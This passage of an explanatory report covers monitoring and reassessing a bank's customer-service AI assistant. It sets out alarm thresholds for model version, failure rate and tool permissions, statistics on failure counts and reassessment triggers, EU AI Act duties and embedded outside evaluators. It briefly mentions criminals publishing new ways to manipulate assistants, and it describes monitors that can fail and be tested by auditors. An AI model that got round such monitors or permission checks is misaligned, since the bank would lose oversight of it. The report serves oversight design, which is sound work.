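| Model version: every reply comes from the version that the risk team tested | Version name in the logs, and hourly probes | Any new name, or a probe alarm that a repeat test confirms | Head of engineering | Restore the tested version if possible, and start new tests within 48 hours |
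| Failure rate: no more than 20 serious failures a day | Serious failures that staff confirm each week | 145 | Head of risk | Switch off the affected subject, find the cause and retest |
| Tool access: the assistant can look up a balance and freeze a card, and nothing else | Daily comparison of its permissions with the approved list | Any difference | Security manager | Remove the new permission until the risk team has tested it |

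The 2 per cent threshold for young customers equals 28,000 conversations a week. The bank might reach it soon after launching an account for teenagers, even if the assistant had not changed. An assistant that explains overdrafts well to adults may confuse a 14-year-old. A participant at the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that the stakes depend on who the users are, for example children or doctors.

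The threshold for failures must allow for the fact that staff see only the failures that reach them. If the monitor and a second judge each recognise 90 per cent of failures, staff will confirm about 16 of the day's 20 failures, or 113 a week. The weekly count will typically vary by about 11 by chance. If failures occur independently, a count of 145 or more will happen by chance about once in eight years. If the true failure rate rises by half, the count will reach 145 in about 98 per cent of weeks. If the rate doubles, staff will probably confirm the 145th failure on the fifth day.

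Real failures often share a cause and arrive in clusters, so the bank should expect more false alarms than this. It should also investigate a sudden fall in the count. If confirmed failures drop from 113 to 60 in a week, the assistant may have improved, or the monitor may have stopped working.

The checks on model version and tool access are simpler because a program can compare two version names or two lists of permissions without analysing what any message means. Semantic monitoring is most useful for counting failures, and it can help check the user population when account records are misleading, such as when a child uses a parent's login. A bank with a small budget should set up the simple comparisons first.

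The thresholds must be specific enough to force a decision. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, which scored what companies had written rather than what they did, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" that left major decisions open. If the bank's policy were that staff "may consider a review if failures become excessive", the head of risk could do nothing about 300 failures in a week and still comply.

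Existing software is unlikely to connect all these parts for the bank. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools and methods for running machine-learning systems responsibly. It found that most handled isolated tasks, such as detecting drift or keeping records, and rarely linked live signals to the people responsible and to evidence of compliance. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. Selecting the studies took a good deal of judgement, as the reviewers' initial agreement about which full papers to include was low (a kappa of 0.28). But a bank can make many of the missing connections itself with a shared document that names the owners and a monthly meeting at which they report.

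### When to assess again

A reassessment trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the bank to repeat the assessment once someone observes that the condition has been met. A trigger can be scheduled for a date or event-driven, like each threshold in the table.

If the bank reassesses only once a year and a model update arrives at a random time, the new version will run for an average of six months before it is assessed. An update that raised serious failures from 20 to 40 a day would cause about 3,600 extra failures over those six months. If a version alarm led the bank to retest and restore the old model within two weeks, there would be at most 280 extra failures. This assumes that the new tests are large enough to detect the difference, and 3,000 clean conversations might not be enough.

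Event-driven triggers can miss important changes that happen outside the bank. For example, criminals may publish a new way to manipulate assistants while the model, customers and tools stay the same, and none of the four indicators will move until somebody uses it successfully. Stelling and colleagues similarly note that the most advanced models may need updated safeguards even when their abilities have not changed. A scheduled assessment prompts the risk team to look for such developments.

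Testing at fixed intervals also requires a safety margin. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds that provide such a margin. If a model stays below the alert level for a dangerous capability, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the danger level. Barrett and colleagues object that some of the underlying abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer is trying to increase them. The faster those abilities improve, the wider the margin must be or the sooner the next test must come.

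Practitioners have not settled how often to reassess. Participants at the NIST workshops asked Rao and colleagues what the right cadence was, whether events or dates should determine it, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The survey also quotes research questions about which criteria should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluation should stop, but it gives no answers.

The bank could run a full assessment every year, a fixed set of attacks every month, and partial tests after each trigger. Partial tests are important because triggers will sometimes be false alarms. If every alarm led to weeks of work, engineers would have a reason to describe each change as too small to count. The bank can stop assessing a version when no customer can reach it, including through an old copy of the bank's app.

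The bank can usefully compare results from different dates only if it records how it got them. Kovrr recommends storing the number of attempts, the attack categories, the date and the model version with every result. The bank can then compare "no successful attacks in 400 attempts on the March version" with the same test on the September version, which it couldn't do if it had recorded only "passed".

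Workshop participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, another question that Rao and colleagues leave open. One workable distinction is that the operator monitors its own system day by day, while an auditor from outside the team examines a defined scope on a defined date. That scope should include the monitor itself. For example, an auditor could place 50 invented failures in the bank's traffic and count how many reach a reviewer. This would help answer another participant's question about how anyone can trust a company to monitor its own compliance.

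### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act combines assessment with monitoring for high-risk systems. A bank that has an assistant built and runs it under its own name counts as a provider under the Act. An assistant that is not high-risk at launch would become high-risk if the bank let it judge loan applicants. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the Act puts systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness in this category. Adding a tool to the assistant could therefore bring new legal duties as well as new dangers.

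Article 9 also requires providers to evaluate risks that monitoring reveals after release, and Article 72 requires them to have a post-market monitoring system. The definition in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers all the activities by which providers collect and review experience from an AI system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

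Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke covers changes to the system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid some repeat assessments by planning updates in the first one. An influx of teenage customers would not seem to qualify, because it is not a change to the system. A silent update might qualify if it affected compliance, but the bank would first have to discover it.

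Most of these duties are not yet in force because the EU postponed them through a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would include a credit-scoring tool, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms the 2027 date.

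The starting date for monitoring is less clear for products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the Article 72 duties for some of these systems as applying from 2 August 2026, two years before the date Cuatrecasas gives for the high-risk rules. A manufacturer should get legal advice before assuming it can wait. The amendment, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Article 9, but it allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for certain products where other EU safety law gives at least equal protection.

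Rao and colleagues cite OMB M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's budget office, for its requirements on continuous monitoring. It applies to federal agencies, which must test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. It places no direct duty on a private bank. Illinois SB 315 instead relies on annual audits, starting in 2028. An annual audit can check whether a company's daily monitoring works, but is too infrequent to replace that monitoring.

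None of these duties specifically requires a provider to monitor the meaning of traffic. Under the EU definition, a provider could gather experience from customer complaints, transcripts that staff read at random, or an embedding-based monitor. Semantic monitoring is a sensible choice for a chatbot, whose failures are mostly in its wording, but a provider would have to justify it by its results rather than as a legal requirement.

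### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Such evaluators could combine an assessor's independence with a monitor's continuous access. Participants at the NIST workshops had complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off and had asked Rao and colleagues how to build something lasting.

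The DeepMind review shows what information outsiders lack when they work from published documents. Barrett and colleagues received one clarification from DeepMind before they started, and the company had an opportunity to comment near the end. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment, which teams would use the model, or what human oversight would involve. They spent time reconstructing information that an evaluator inside the company could have requested quickly.

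Embedded evaluators would need some power over decisions as well as access. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies they studied made no documented commitment to involve internal auditors, and that most did not describe a senior executive dedicated to risk. An evaluator who can read everything but cannot publish a finding or delay a release could end up in the same position as the expert testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off.

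By early October 2026 the two commitments were only weeks old. A promise to admit evaluators doesn't establish which systems they could examine, who paid them, what they found or whether the company changed a decision as a result, so a useful record of the commitments would include all four.

The bank would still have to do most of its own monitoring and assessment even if the model developer had good evaluators. They might detect that a new version leaks personal information more readily and tell the developer's customers before the bank's probes raised an alarm, but they would not see the bank's system prompt, its price list or the permissions of its card-freezing tool.
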